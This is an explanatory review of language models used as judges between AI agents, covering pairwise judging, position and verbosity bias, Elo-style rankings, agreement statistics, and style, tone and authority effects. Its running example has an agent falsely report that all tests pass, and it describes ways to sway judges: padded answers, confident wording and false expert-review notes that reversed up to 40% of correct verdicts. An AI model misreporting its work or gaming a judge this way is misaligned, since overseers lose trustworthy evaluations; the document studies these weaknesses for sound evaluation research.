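# Language models as judges between AI agents: verbosity bias, calibration, and separating evidence from verdict

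## How does a language model decide which of two agents did better?

An LLM judge is a large language model that assesses another model's output. A developer gives the judge a prompt containing the output and instructions for assessing it, and the judge's reply is the assessment. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), this reply can be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. Researchers first studied the method systematically in 2023, on chatbots. Developers now also use it on agents, which are language models that act over many steps by calling tools, editing files or browsing the web.

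In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one output and scores it on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie.

Agents are harder to assess than chatbots because a judge has to look at more than a single reply. An agent's run produces a trajectory, which is the full record of its messages, tool calls, results and final state. The agent's closing message may not match that final state. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent ends its run by saying that the flight is booked, but the reservation may not exist in the database.

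Suppose two coding agents receive the same bug report about a program that crashes when a user leaves the date field empty. Agent A fixes the crash by changing three lines and describes the change in two sentences. Agent B rewrites the whole date module and writes a long report with headings, a summary table and the claim that all tests pass. In fact, one test fails. Agent A did better, so a good judge should pick it.

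This bug doesn't need a judge, because running the test suite would immediately show that Agent B's claim is false. Benchmarks for coding agents often work that way. SWE-bench Verified, as Anthropic describes it, gives an agent a real issue from a Python project and accepts the fix only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. Judges are used where no such check exists. A market survey, for example, has no test suite or reference answer, and experts may disagree on whether it is comprehensive. Even for code, tests don't measure everything a developer cares about, such as whether a colleague could maintain the result. A wrong verdict on the date bug is easy to spot because the right answer is known, but most real uses of a judge have no known right answer.

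People can also make these comparisons, but they are slow. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, and each comparison took over an hour on average.

Judges' verdicts now affect both benchmark scores and training. The testing firm Artificial Analysis bases 15% of its headline Intelligence Index on AA-Briefcase, a test built on multi-week office projects, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The AA-Briefcase score combines pass/fail checks with pairwise verdicts on the quality of the analysis and the presentation. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) turns pairwise preferences between a coding agent's trajectories into numerical rewards for training, so the agent could learn a systematic error in the verdicts.

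### One comparison, step by step

The evaluator first chooses what the judge will see. For the date bug, this could be the two final reports, the code changes, or the entire trajectories with their test logs. The choice matters because a judge that sees only Agent B's report cannot discover the failed test. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) uses a judge to compare finished files, such as slides, videos and web pages. Scripts first convert documents to page images, web pages to screenshots, and videos to sampled frames so that the model can process them.

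The judge then receives a prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a template for comparing chatbots that has the usual parts: the user's question, two answers labeled A and B, and instructions for the judge. The judge should be impartial and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It should give a short explanation, then a verdict of A, B or a tie in a fixed format. It should also ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. Ignoring length conflicts slightly with considering depth and detail, because an answer with more of both is usually longer.

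The model generates its verdict the same way as the rest of its reply, piece by piece, with no separate calculation. Each piece is based on all the text before it, including the model's own explanation. For the date bug, a judge might write that Agent A's fix removes the cause of the crash while Agent B's claim conflicts with the test log, and then pick A. Or it might write that Agent B was more thorough and documented its work better, and then pick B. Some judges favor the longer output just because it is longer, which researchers call verbosity bias.

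Evaluators differ in the options they allow. Gu and colleagues describe a two-option form that forces a choice, a three-option form that adds a tie, and a four-option form that splits the tie into "both good" and "both bad". The four-option form is useful for comparing agents because two failed fixes and two sound ones would otherwise both be recorded as ties.

Judges often favor an output because of where it appears in the prompt, which is called position bias. The evaluator therefore calls the judge twice, swapping the two outputs the second time. Zheng and colleagues proposed a conservative rule in which an output wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders.

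| Call 1 (Agent A's output first) | Call 2 (Agent B's output first) | Combined verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First output better | Second output better | Agent A wins |
| Second output better | First output better | Agent B wins |
| First output better | First output better | Tie |
| Second output better | Second output better | Tie |
| Tie in either call | Any | Tie |

Two outputs can differ in quality even when the judge's verdict flips. If a judge picked whichever output came first both times for the date bug, the rule would record a tie between a fix that works and one that does not. Brocai and Becker (2026) found in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that flips occur mostly on pairs that are close in quality, so recording a tie is usually a smaller error than this.

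Swapping doubles the number of calls. Zheng and colleagues also describe a less expensive option, which is to show each pair once in random order and let the position bias cancel out over many comparisons. Artificial Analysis does this for GDPval-AA, its version of *GDPval* for agents. For each comparison it also draws the judge from a panel of three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Randomizing works for averages, but any single verdict, such as the one on the date bug, is as exposed to position bias as before.

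### From verdicts to a ranking

One bug is little evidence of which agent is better, so suppose the evaluator runs both agents on 100 tasks and has the judge compare each pair of results in both orders. Agent A wins in both orders on 48 tasks and Agent B on 32. On the other 20, the verdict changes with the order, so they count as ties. The usual convention gives each agent half a win for a tie, so Agent A has 48 + 10 = 58 wins, a win rate of 58%. Dropping the ties instead would give 48 out of 80, or 60%, so a published win rate is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted.

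With two agents, the win rate is all one needs. With ten it becomes awkward, especially if they have not all met each other equally often, and evaluators turn to the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each agent a strength, θ, and assumes that the chance of one agent beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

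A fitting procedure then finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. For two agents, the difference in strength is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning, which here is ln(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32.

Leaderboards usually convert this log-odds figure to the Elo rating scale from chess, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The standard conversion, which *RankJudge* (2026) also uses, multiplies the base-10 logarithm of the odds by 400. In the example, 400 × log₁₀(0.58 / 0.42) is about 56 points.

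The 56-point gap contains no more information than the 58% did, but gaps can be added. If Agent B leads a third agent, C, by 100 points, the model predicts that Agent A leads C by 156 points and would win about 71% of their comparisons, even if the two have never met. This holds only as far as a single number can capture each agent's ability. If C is strong where A is weak, the prediction will be off.

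Leaderboard scores labeled "Elo" often actually come from a Bradley–Terry fit, as they do for GDPval-AA. The original Elo method updates the ratings after each match, in sequence. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) preferred Bradley–Terry because it estimates all the strengths together from the full set of comparisons.

A 56-point Elo lead from 100 tasks is also uncertain. The standard error of the win rate is about 4.4 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 49% to 67%, or from about −4 to +120 Elo points, which just includes an even match. More tasks would narrow the interval, but pairwise judging requires many more calls as the number of agents grows. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and judging each pair on 100 tasks in both orders requires 9,000 calls, compared with 1,000 for scoring each output once.

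Remeli and Hardt tested whether rankings built this way match accuracy, using five benchmarks with known answers. They had a fairly small model, gpt-oss-20b, compare answers from 10 to 27 models per benchmark without access to the correct answers. On four of the benchmarks, the resulting Bradley–Terry ranking ordered only 6 to 9% of model pairs differently from the ranking by accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the figure was 20%. These results are encouraging for rankings but give weaker support for individual verdicts, because in almost 60% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not determine which was better. Answers to benchmark questions are also much simpler than an agent's run.

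### Checking a judge against people

Most tasks that call for a judge have no answer key, so researchers compare judges with people. Agreement is the share of verdicts that match a reference label, usually a human preference. If a judge and an expert each pick a winner for 100 pairs and choose the same one 80 times, agreement is 80%. That sounds better than it is, since two people tossing coins would match on about half the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

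κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If agreement is 80% and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, includes a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label, so it is not always 50%. If Agent A is so much stronger that the judge and the expert both pick it 90% of the time, they would match by chance on 82% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and 80% agreement would give a kappa of about −0.1. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash judged whether coding agents had overstepped their limits. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.85 on one kind of violation and about zero on two others, which were so rare that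 chance agreement was close to 100%. A kappa near zero can therefore come from a poor judge or from a lopsided set of cases, and readers need to check the labels themselves to tell which.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues published the result that established LLM judges. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include writing, math and coding. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 also judged each pair in both orders. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. When ties were included, and verdicts that changed with the order were counted as ties, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. Random guessing would give 50% without ties and 33% with them. If those are the chance figures, GPT-4's kappa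 is about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them, so whether it looks like a strong or middling judge depends on how ties are treated.

The 85% agreement is partly due to easy pairs. The six chatbots ranged from GPT-4 itself down to LLaMA-13B, a small model with no training as an assistant. Agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for those far apart in quality. Comparisons between two good agents fall at the lower end of that range.

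Judges have improved a great deal since then, but their agreement with humans on MT-Bench has barely changed. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on the benchmark, including the leading models of April 2026. They matched the human label on 79 to 85% of the items without ties, and their kappas were 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the gap between the two measures to chance agreement. Ties probably account for much of it, since the agreement figure excludes them and kappa appears to include them. The kappa range also fits the 0.49 for GPT-4 with ties.

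The labels probably explain the lack of progress more than the judges do. People agree with each other only 81% of the time, so a judge has little room to rise above 85%. JudgeBench's labels instead record which answer is objectively correct. On that benchmark, Norman and colleagues found that the weakest judges had a kappa below 0.3, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88, with 96% agreement.

The same pattern appears in judgments of agents' work. Experts on *GDPval* agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons between two pieces of work, and an automated grader trained to imitate them agreed with them on 66%. In *MKA* (2026), human raters and an automated grader instead marked agents' work pass or fail on one specific criterion at a time. The raters agreed with each other 99.8% of the time, and the grader agreed with them 96.2% (kappa 0.91).

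## Do judges prefer longer answers?

In the date bug example, Agent B's report is much longer than Agent A's two sentences, and a judge might prefer it for that reason alone. Counting how often longer answers win cannot show whether judges do this, because longer answers are often better. They may cover more of the question or explain a step that a short answer leaves out. Verbosity bias is the part of the preference for longer answers that quality does not justify, so a test for it has to hold quality fixed or measure quality independently.

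In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had a small chatbot write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, including one for a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of these answers, judging each pair in both orders. When two answers differed greatly in length, it almost always picked the longer one. The researchers did not count this as evidence of bias, because the longer answers may have been better.

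Collecting more verdicts does not help, as Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* They added a length term to the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a quality θ and a marker x, which is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, and c is the bonus that the judge gives for elaboration:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B)))

Under this model, an elaborate answer of quality 2 with a bonus of 1 wins exactly as often as an elaborate answer of quality 3 with no bonus. Raising θ for every elaborate answer and lowering c by the same amount leaves all the win rates unchanged, so the verdicts determine only the sum θ + cx. In their tests, increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold added no information about c.

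Any estimate of c from such verdicts therefore depends on an assumption about how length relates to quality, usually that they are unrelated. That assumption was wrong for SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, where longer summaries tended to be better. When Xu and colleagues removed the apparent length effect, the share of the best summaries that the ranking identified fell from 52% to 43%.

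### Separating length from quality

In a padding test, researchers lengthen an answer without improving it and ask the judge to compare the two versions. In the model above, both versions have the same θ, so it cancels out and leaves only the bonus for elaboration. A judge that chooses the padded version is rewarding length, provided the added text contributes nothing.

In a truncation test, researchers cut off part of a complete answer, so the longer version is better. This test alone cannot reveal verbosity bias, because a judge that looks only at length and a judge that looks only at quality would both choose the complete answer. But if a judge rejects padding in a separate test, the truncation test shows whether it can tell useless text from useful text or just prefers short answers.

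A third method uses ordinary pairs of answers for which human preferences exist. Saito and colleagues compare how often the judge disagrees with people in two groups of pairs:

Verbosity bias = P(judge disagrees | people chose the shorter answer) − P(judge disagrees | people chose the longer answer)

Verbosity bias is the rate at which a judge disagrees with people when they chose the shorter answer, minus the rate when they chose the longer one. If those rates are 40% and 10%, the bias is 0.30. A judge that always picked the longer answer would score 1, and one that picked at random would score 0. A negative score means the judge favors shorter answers. On a public dataset of conversations between people and chatbots, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) applies the same measure, written as a difference in accuracy, to judges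 that assess answers about images.

The formula accounts for which answer is longer but not by how much, a limitation that Saito and colleagues acknowledge. A judge's score could stay near zero even if its agreement with people depended strongly on the length gap, so the researchers also recommend plotting agreement against that gap.

A judge can also get a high score without valuing length for its own sake. Suppose people choose the longer answer 60% of the time, and a judge cannot tell which of two answers is better. It would agree with people most often, 60% of the time, by always choosing the longer one, and its verbosity bias would then be 1.

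In their 2023 study of MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues tested judges with a "repetitive list" attack. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the new list in front of the original, so that each item appeared twice in different words. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so in 2 (8.7%).

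These judges are long out of date, but GPT-4's results show how much the measured bias depends on the test. GPT-4 nearly passed the repetitive-list test but still had a verbosity bias of 0.33 on the human-labeled conversations. A judge that catches an easily spotted repeated list may still favor length when the extra text is less obviously useless.

### Two results from 2026 that seem to conflict

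*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers to questions about math, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer to each question, averaging 64 words, and a padded version, averaging 178 words, that elaborated without adding facts. Since neither version should be better, the right verdict is a tie. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the longer text minus the share on which it prefers the shorter, so it runs from −1 to +1. Another 25 pairs compared complete answers, which averaged 485 words, with versions cut to about 40% of their length.

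The score is "length-aware", meaning that it is based on which text is longer. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" version came out shorter than the base answer, so the longer text was in the first position in 34 pairs and in the second in 16. An earlier version of the paper counted preferences by position and concluded that all the judges preferred concise answers. Under that method, a judge that always chose the longer text would score (34 − 16) / 50 = +0.36 instead of +1.

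On the corrected measure, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred the longer text (+0.44 and +0.40), while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter text (−0.12). All five judges chose the complete answer in at least 88% of the truncation pairs, so Claude's score does not come from a general preference for short answers.

Norman and colleagues found almost no length preference in any of the 21 judges they audited on MT-Bench, as part of a study of about 541,000 judgments. They measured verbosity bias as the Pearson correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the verdict, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge. They conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially since 2023, but they do not claim that the bias has disappeared under other prompts or tasks.

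| Judge | Padding score | Complete answer chosen over truncated one | Correlation on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | 0.0035 |

The choice of judges cannot explain the gap, because all five judges in the padding test are among the 21. The different scales explain little of it either. If a judge had a net preference of +0.44 for the longer text on all kinds of pairs, and length differences followed a bell curve, its correlation would be about 0.35.

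The choice of answer pairs probably explains more. In a padding test, the two texts should be equally good, so little besides length can decide the verdict. MT-Bench compares a wide range of chatbots, so quality decides many of the comparisons. A judge that used length only to break near-ties would show a much weaker preference for longer answers on MT-Bench than in a padding test.

The prompts differ too. Norman and colleagues used a single comparison prompt and turned off or limited built-in reasoning in models that had it. Soumik's basic prompt asked for a verdict with reasons. A version that required step-by-step analysis before the verdict raised GPT-4o's padding score from −0.04 to +0.26. The prompt can therefore change the result considerably, but nobody has run both tests with the same prompt.

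A more basic problem is that the correlation does not control for quality. If the longer answers on MT-Bench are better on average, an unbiased judge should have a positive correlation, and a correlation of zero would mean that the judge underrates long answers. If the longer answers are worse on average, a judge that prefers length could still have a correlation of zero. So neither a near-zero nor a high correlation is enough to show whether a judge is biased.

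The correlations are also surprisingly small. With MT-Bench's 2,391 comparisons, chance would typically move a correlation by about 0.02 in either direction, yet 17 of the 21 judges are within 0.005 of zero. These judges usually agree with people on MT-Bench, so if people favor longer answers there, as they do in other datasets, even an unbiased judge should show a noticeable positive correlation.

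One possible cause is how the audit combined the two answer orders. If the verdict changed sign when the answers swapped places but the length difference did not, any length preference would cancel out. This is speculation, but Norman and colleagues plan to release the individual verdicts, which would show whether it is right.

The padding test used only 50 pairs, so its margin of error is up to about 0.28 either way, and only Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly above zero. In the 16 pairs where the expansion failed, the longer text is the original answer, so choosing it does not mean choosing filler. A judge that picked the original in all 16 and had no preference in the other 34 would score +0.32. That could explain all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's score, but not all of Llama's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The padding test is still the better evidence of the two, and it suggests that some judges favor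 longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing.

### Filler that looks like substance

Xu and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled test on fifteen judges. They built answers to factual questions from a fixed number of true and false statements, so they knew each answer's quality, measured as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. They then added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to some answers, regardless of quality. This made length unrelated to quality, so it is reasonable to estimate the elaboration bonus c.

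Each pool contained 30 answers, five of them entirely correct. The judge compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers checked how many of the five correct answers reached the top five of the resulting ranking. The table shows eight of the fifteen judges. The bonuses are useful for comparing judges but not as absolute measurements.

| Judge | Elaboration bonus (c) | Correct answers in the top five | Pools tested |
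|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.78 | 50% | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +1.32 | 60% | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.98 | 56% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.46 | 100% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.22 | 100% | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.14 | 100% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | 100% | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 93% | 3 |

Cheap judges rewarded the empty clauses heavily, and the strongest models hardly did, though the evidence on the latter is thin because Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged only one pool. A judge can also favor length and still produce a perfect top five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave longer answers a moderate bonus but ranked the correct answers first because the differences in quality outweighed it. The same may be true of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did well here but strongly preferred the longer text when the two texts were supposed to be equally good. Two capable agents may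 well produce work of similar quality, and a small bonus for length could then decide the verdict.

The kind of filler also matters. In a separate check using pairs with equal content, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated version every time but penalized obvious filler. The bias appears to favor text that looks substantial rather than length itself, which would explain how GPT-4 could resist answers padded with repeated lists in 2023 and still lean toward longer answers elsewhere. GPT-4o-mini also had the highest correlation in the MT-Bench audit, but it was only 0.010, so that measure barely detected the preference seen in the controlled pairs.

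An evaluator who tests a judge only on ordinary data can miss its length bias. LLMBar is a benchmark of 419 human-labeled pairs of answers, and in some pairs the worse answer is superficially attractive. In Neighbor, one subset of such pairs, the longer answer was better in only 13% of pairs, but GPT-4o-mini chose it in 40%. In the Natural subset, which was not designed to mislead the judge, the longer answer was better in 56% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini chose it in 55%. Agent B's report, with its summary table and its false claim about the tests, is closer to the Neighbor pairs.

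Some models prefer shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, which developers train to score outputs, on correct and incorrect solutions to school math problems. Four of them were less accurate when the correct solution was the verbose one. One of these, Skywork-Qwen-8B, picked the correct solution 85% of the time when it was concise and 71% when it was verbose. The fifth model, the older DeBERTa, was more accurate when the correct solution was verbose, at 84% compared with 50%. Because the direction of length bias varies between models, as Claude Haiku's negative bonus also shows, evaluators need to measure it for each judge before they try to correct it.

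### When people prefer longer answers too

People also tend to choose longer answers, as they did in the conversations that Saito and colleagues used. The researchers suggest that judges may have learned this preference from human choices like these. They argue that a judge standing in for human raters only needs to reach the same verdicts as people, whether or not the longer answers are more helpful. On this view, a judge is biased only if it prefers longer answers more strongly than people do.

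By that standard, a judge can prefer longer answers without having a verbosity bias. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) collected about 90,000 human evaluations of models in ten Indian languages and had GPT-4 evaluate the same outputs. Three people judged each of the 21,690 pairwise comparisons. Both GPT-4 and the human raters tended to prefer the longer answer, the humans slightly more so. GPT-4 chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when the difference was 40 to 100 words. Its preference weakened beyond 100 words, possibly because very long answers in these languages contained gibberish.

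In more recent data, judges prefer longer answers somewhat more than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. On average, the judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and the annotators in 60.2%, a difference of about five percentage points. Ten of the twelve judges chose it more often than the annotators did. People therefore share most of the judges' preference for length.

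Within that average, the judges' excess depended heavily on the length gap. On overall quality, it was −0.2 points when the lengths differed by less than 25% and +9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Saito's formula would combine these cases into one number. The larger figure is more relevant to an evaluator when one agent writes a short summary and the other a long report.

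The excess also varied with the question. It was 6.5 points when judges chose the more natural-sounding answer and 1.4 points when they chose the one more relevant to the request. In Hindi it was slightly negative because the annotators favored longer answers especially often. These figures come from ordinary answers, in which length and content vary together, so part of the excess may come from judges and people disagreeing about content rather than length. The human baseline is also uncertain because only one annotator labeled each pair, although a second person reviewed the labels.

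If human raters and the judge both prefer longer answers, whether that preference is a bias depends on what the verdict is for. A developer who wants to predict which output users will choose has no reason to remove a preference that users share. But if the goal is to find out which agent fixed the date bug, Agent B's long report could mislead both the raters and the judge, and comparing their verdicts would not reveal the error. Finding it requires pairs whose right answer does not depend on anyone's preference, such as a text and a padded copy of it, or two fixes that a test suite can check.

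## Do judges reward polish over substance?

Agent B's report on the date bug looks better than Agent A's two sentences in more ways than length. The report has headings and a summary table, reads smoothly, and states flatly that all tests pass. It could also carry a label, such as a note that a senior engineer has approved it. A judge has a style bias if it favors such features more than the content justifies. Formatting, fluency, tone and labels need separate tests because a judge can be biased by one and not another.

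The tests share a basic method, which Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, applied to twelve biases. They change one feature of an answer or its prompt, usually without changing the answer's meaning, and check whether the verdict changes. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) writes the standard for an unbiased judge as an equation, where s is the judge's score, x is the input, and T is a change that preserves the answer's facts and logic:

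E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

The average score should be the same before and after the change T. Finding a T that leaves the content alone is difficult because a language model usually does the rewriting and may alter more than it should.

Some verdicts also change when a judge receives the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract these chance changes when measuring the effect of a rewrite. If 20% of verdicts change after a rewrite and 5% change when the prompt is repeated, they attribute 15 percentage points to the rewrite.

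### Formatting

The study behind the padding test also has 50 pairs with the same content in two formats. One version uses markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold type, and the other is plain prose. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The score works as in the padding test, so +1 means the judge always chose markdown and −1 means it always chose prose.

Soumik found formatting scores, which measure a judge's preference for markdown, from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without ties, a score of +0.76 would mean choosing markdown 88% of the time. Position bias, measured by showing the judge two identical answers, was at most 0.04. The formatting score was also larger than the absolute value of the padding score for every judge except Llama.

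| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Facts | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |
| All topics | +0.76 | +0.72 | +0.68 | +0.40 | +0.10 |

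Each topic has only ten questions, so the individual scores are rough. Still, three of the five judges chose markdown almost every time on coding questions, the category closest to the date bug. GPT-4o's overall score is low partly because it favored prose for coding and creative writing, which offset its preference for markdown on some other topics.

To check whether markdown is simply easier to read, Soumik and a volunteer each compared 30 of the pairs. Together they chose markdown 57% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it in 53% of the same pairs and the other four judges in 73 to 97%. The two people saw formatted pages, whereas language models read the raw symbols, so any gain in readability should have been larger for the people. But two annotators are very few, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. The experiment also dates from spring 2025, and newer judges may react differently.

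### Fluency

Fluency is harder to isolate, because rewriting a clumsy answer usually makes it clearer too. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead used translation, which keeps the meaning but changes how familiar the text is to the model. Their 11,478 multiple-choice questions had been professionally translated from English into 14 languages. Seven judges each saw a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language. The correct answer was the English one in half of the tests. The prompt told the judges to ignore the language.

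English preference = accuracy when the correct answer is in English − accuracy when the correct answer is in the other language

A judge that is right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second has an English preference of 20 points. When the question was in English, the preference was positive for most judges and languages. When the question was in the other language, Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always favored English, but M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained for multilingual judging, almost always favored the other language. So some judges may favor answers in the question's language rather than English itself.

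To test whether fluency explains the preference, Zhou and colleagues measured each answer's perplexity, which is low when a model finds the text predictable. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. For M-Prometheus-14B on English and Chinese answers, lower perplexity went with a stronger preference, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation (the correlation squared).

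They then fitted two regressions, where y is the strength of the preference for one answer and Δppl is the difference in log perplexity:

y = α₀ + α₁Δppl

y = β₀ + β₁Δppl + γ_language

Adding the language term to perplexity improved the fit, most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. The unpredictability of the text, which perplexity measures, therefore does not fully explain why the judges are less likely to choose Yoruba answers.

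It is uncertain how much each of the two causes contributes. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reword the answers to match each judge's own style before measuring perplexity, and they acknowledge that errors in this step could make language seem more important than it is. Models also split some languages into many more tokens than others, which makes perplexity hard to compare across languages.

Lukassen and colleagues provide more direct evidence on clarity, within one language. They reused pairs of answers to math and science questions in which both answers are correct and complete but one is deliberately less clear. In one example, the less clear answer rambles through the arithmetic in slang and calls the reader "dude". Five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, chose the clearer answer 94 to 98% of the time. The benchmark counts these choices as accurate, which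 is reasonable if the answer is meant to teach somebody. But if it only has to be right, both answers are equally good and the judges' preference is a strong style bias.

Judges do not always favor polish over substance, though. The study also tested eight typed decision models, most of which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option instead of text. When the better answer kept its correct conclusion but its reasoning was replaced with nonsense, the median model's probability for it fell by 0.83. But that nonsense involved unicorn horns and a dragon's scale, which are far easier to notice than one failed test in a long log.

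### Confident tone

Researchers test whether tone affects judges by rewriting an answer to sound more confident while making the same claims. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), more assertive wording shifted outcomes by about 4 to 11 percentage points under the baseline prompt.

Emotional tone can have a much larger effect. Lukassen and colleagues used versions of 150 answer pairs in which one answer had a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone but kept its original conclusion. When the better answer had such a tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The LLM judges of 2026 were also biased on this test, and tone affected them no less than it affected the 2024 judges.

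Some of this effect probably comes from lost clarity. An angry version of a math answer buries the calculation in complaints about having to explain it, so a user might reasonably prefer the calmer one. Some rewrites changed the verdict of almost every LLM judge, while others changed almost none. To measure how much of the effect is due to tone, the rewrites would need to be as clear as the originals.

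A tone test for the date bug would compare "all tests pass" with "all tests seem to pass". Both are false, but a judge without the test log could not detect this. A judge would show style bias if it had the log and still preferred Agent B for sounding certain.

### Labels and signs of authority

Labels are the easiest feature to isolate because the answers can stay the same. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) took 100 pairs of explanations from a question-answering dataset and 100 pairs of short stories. They added a sentence about each text's author or date, then swapped the two labels. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which text was better before and after the swap, and the study measured the shift in how often the first text won.

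| Labels | Texts | Judge | First text wins with first label | First text wins with second label | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 / 1950 | Explanations | GPT-4o | 72% | 42% | 30 points |
| 2025 / 1950 | Explanations | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| Expert / unknown | Explanations | GPT-4o | 62% | 44% | 18 points |
| Human / unknown | Explanations | GPT-4o | 54% | 47% | 7 points |
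| Human / language model | Stories | GPT-4o | 78% | 62% | 16 points |
| Human / language model | Stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 61% | 22 points |
| 2025 / 1950 | Stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 73% | 4 points |

Across all the comparisons, the shifts ranged from 3 to 30 points. The smallest shifts amount to only a few verdicts and could be chance. The largest means that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed, and possibly more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Yet the judges never mentioned a label in their written justifications. They gave reasons such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

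Lukassen and colleagues found that none of the five LLM judges from 2026 they tested was biased by famous model names or by a claim that most people preferred the worse answer. An invented citation could count against an answer. A typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was attached to the worse answer, and fell to 41% when it was attached to the better one. The 2026 LLM judges were also biased when the better answer had the citation. Distrusting the citations may have been sensible, because they were fake and sometimes absurd.

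Authority still strongly affects judges when a note states a conclusion about an agent's run. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges that could read the full trajectory and use tools to check the result. When a false note said that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict, the judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset.

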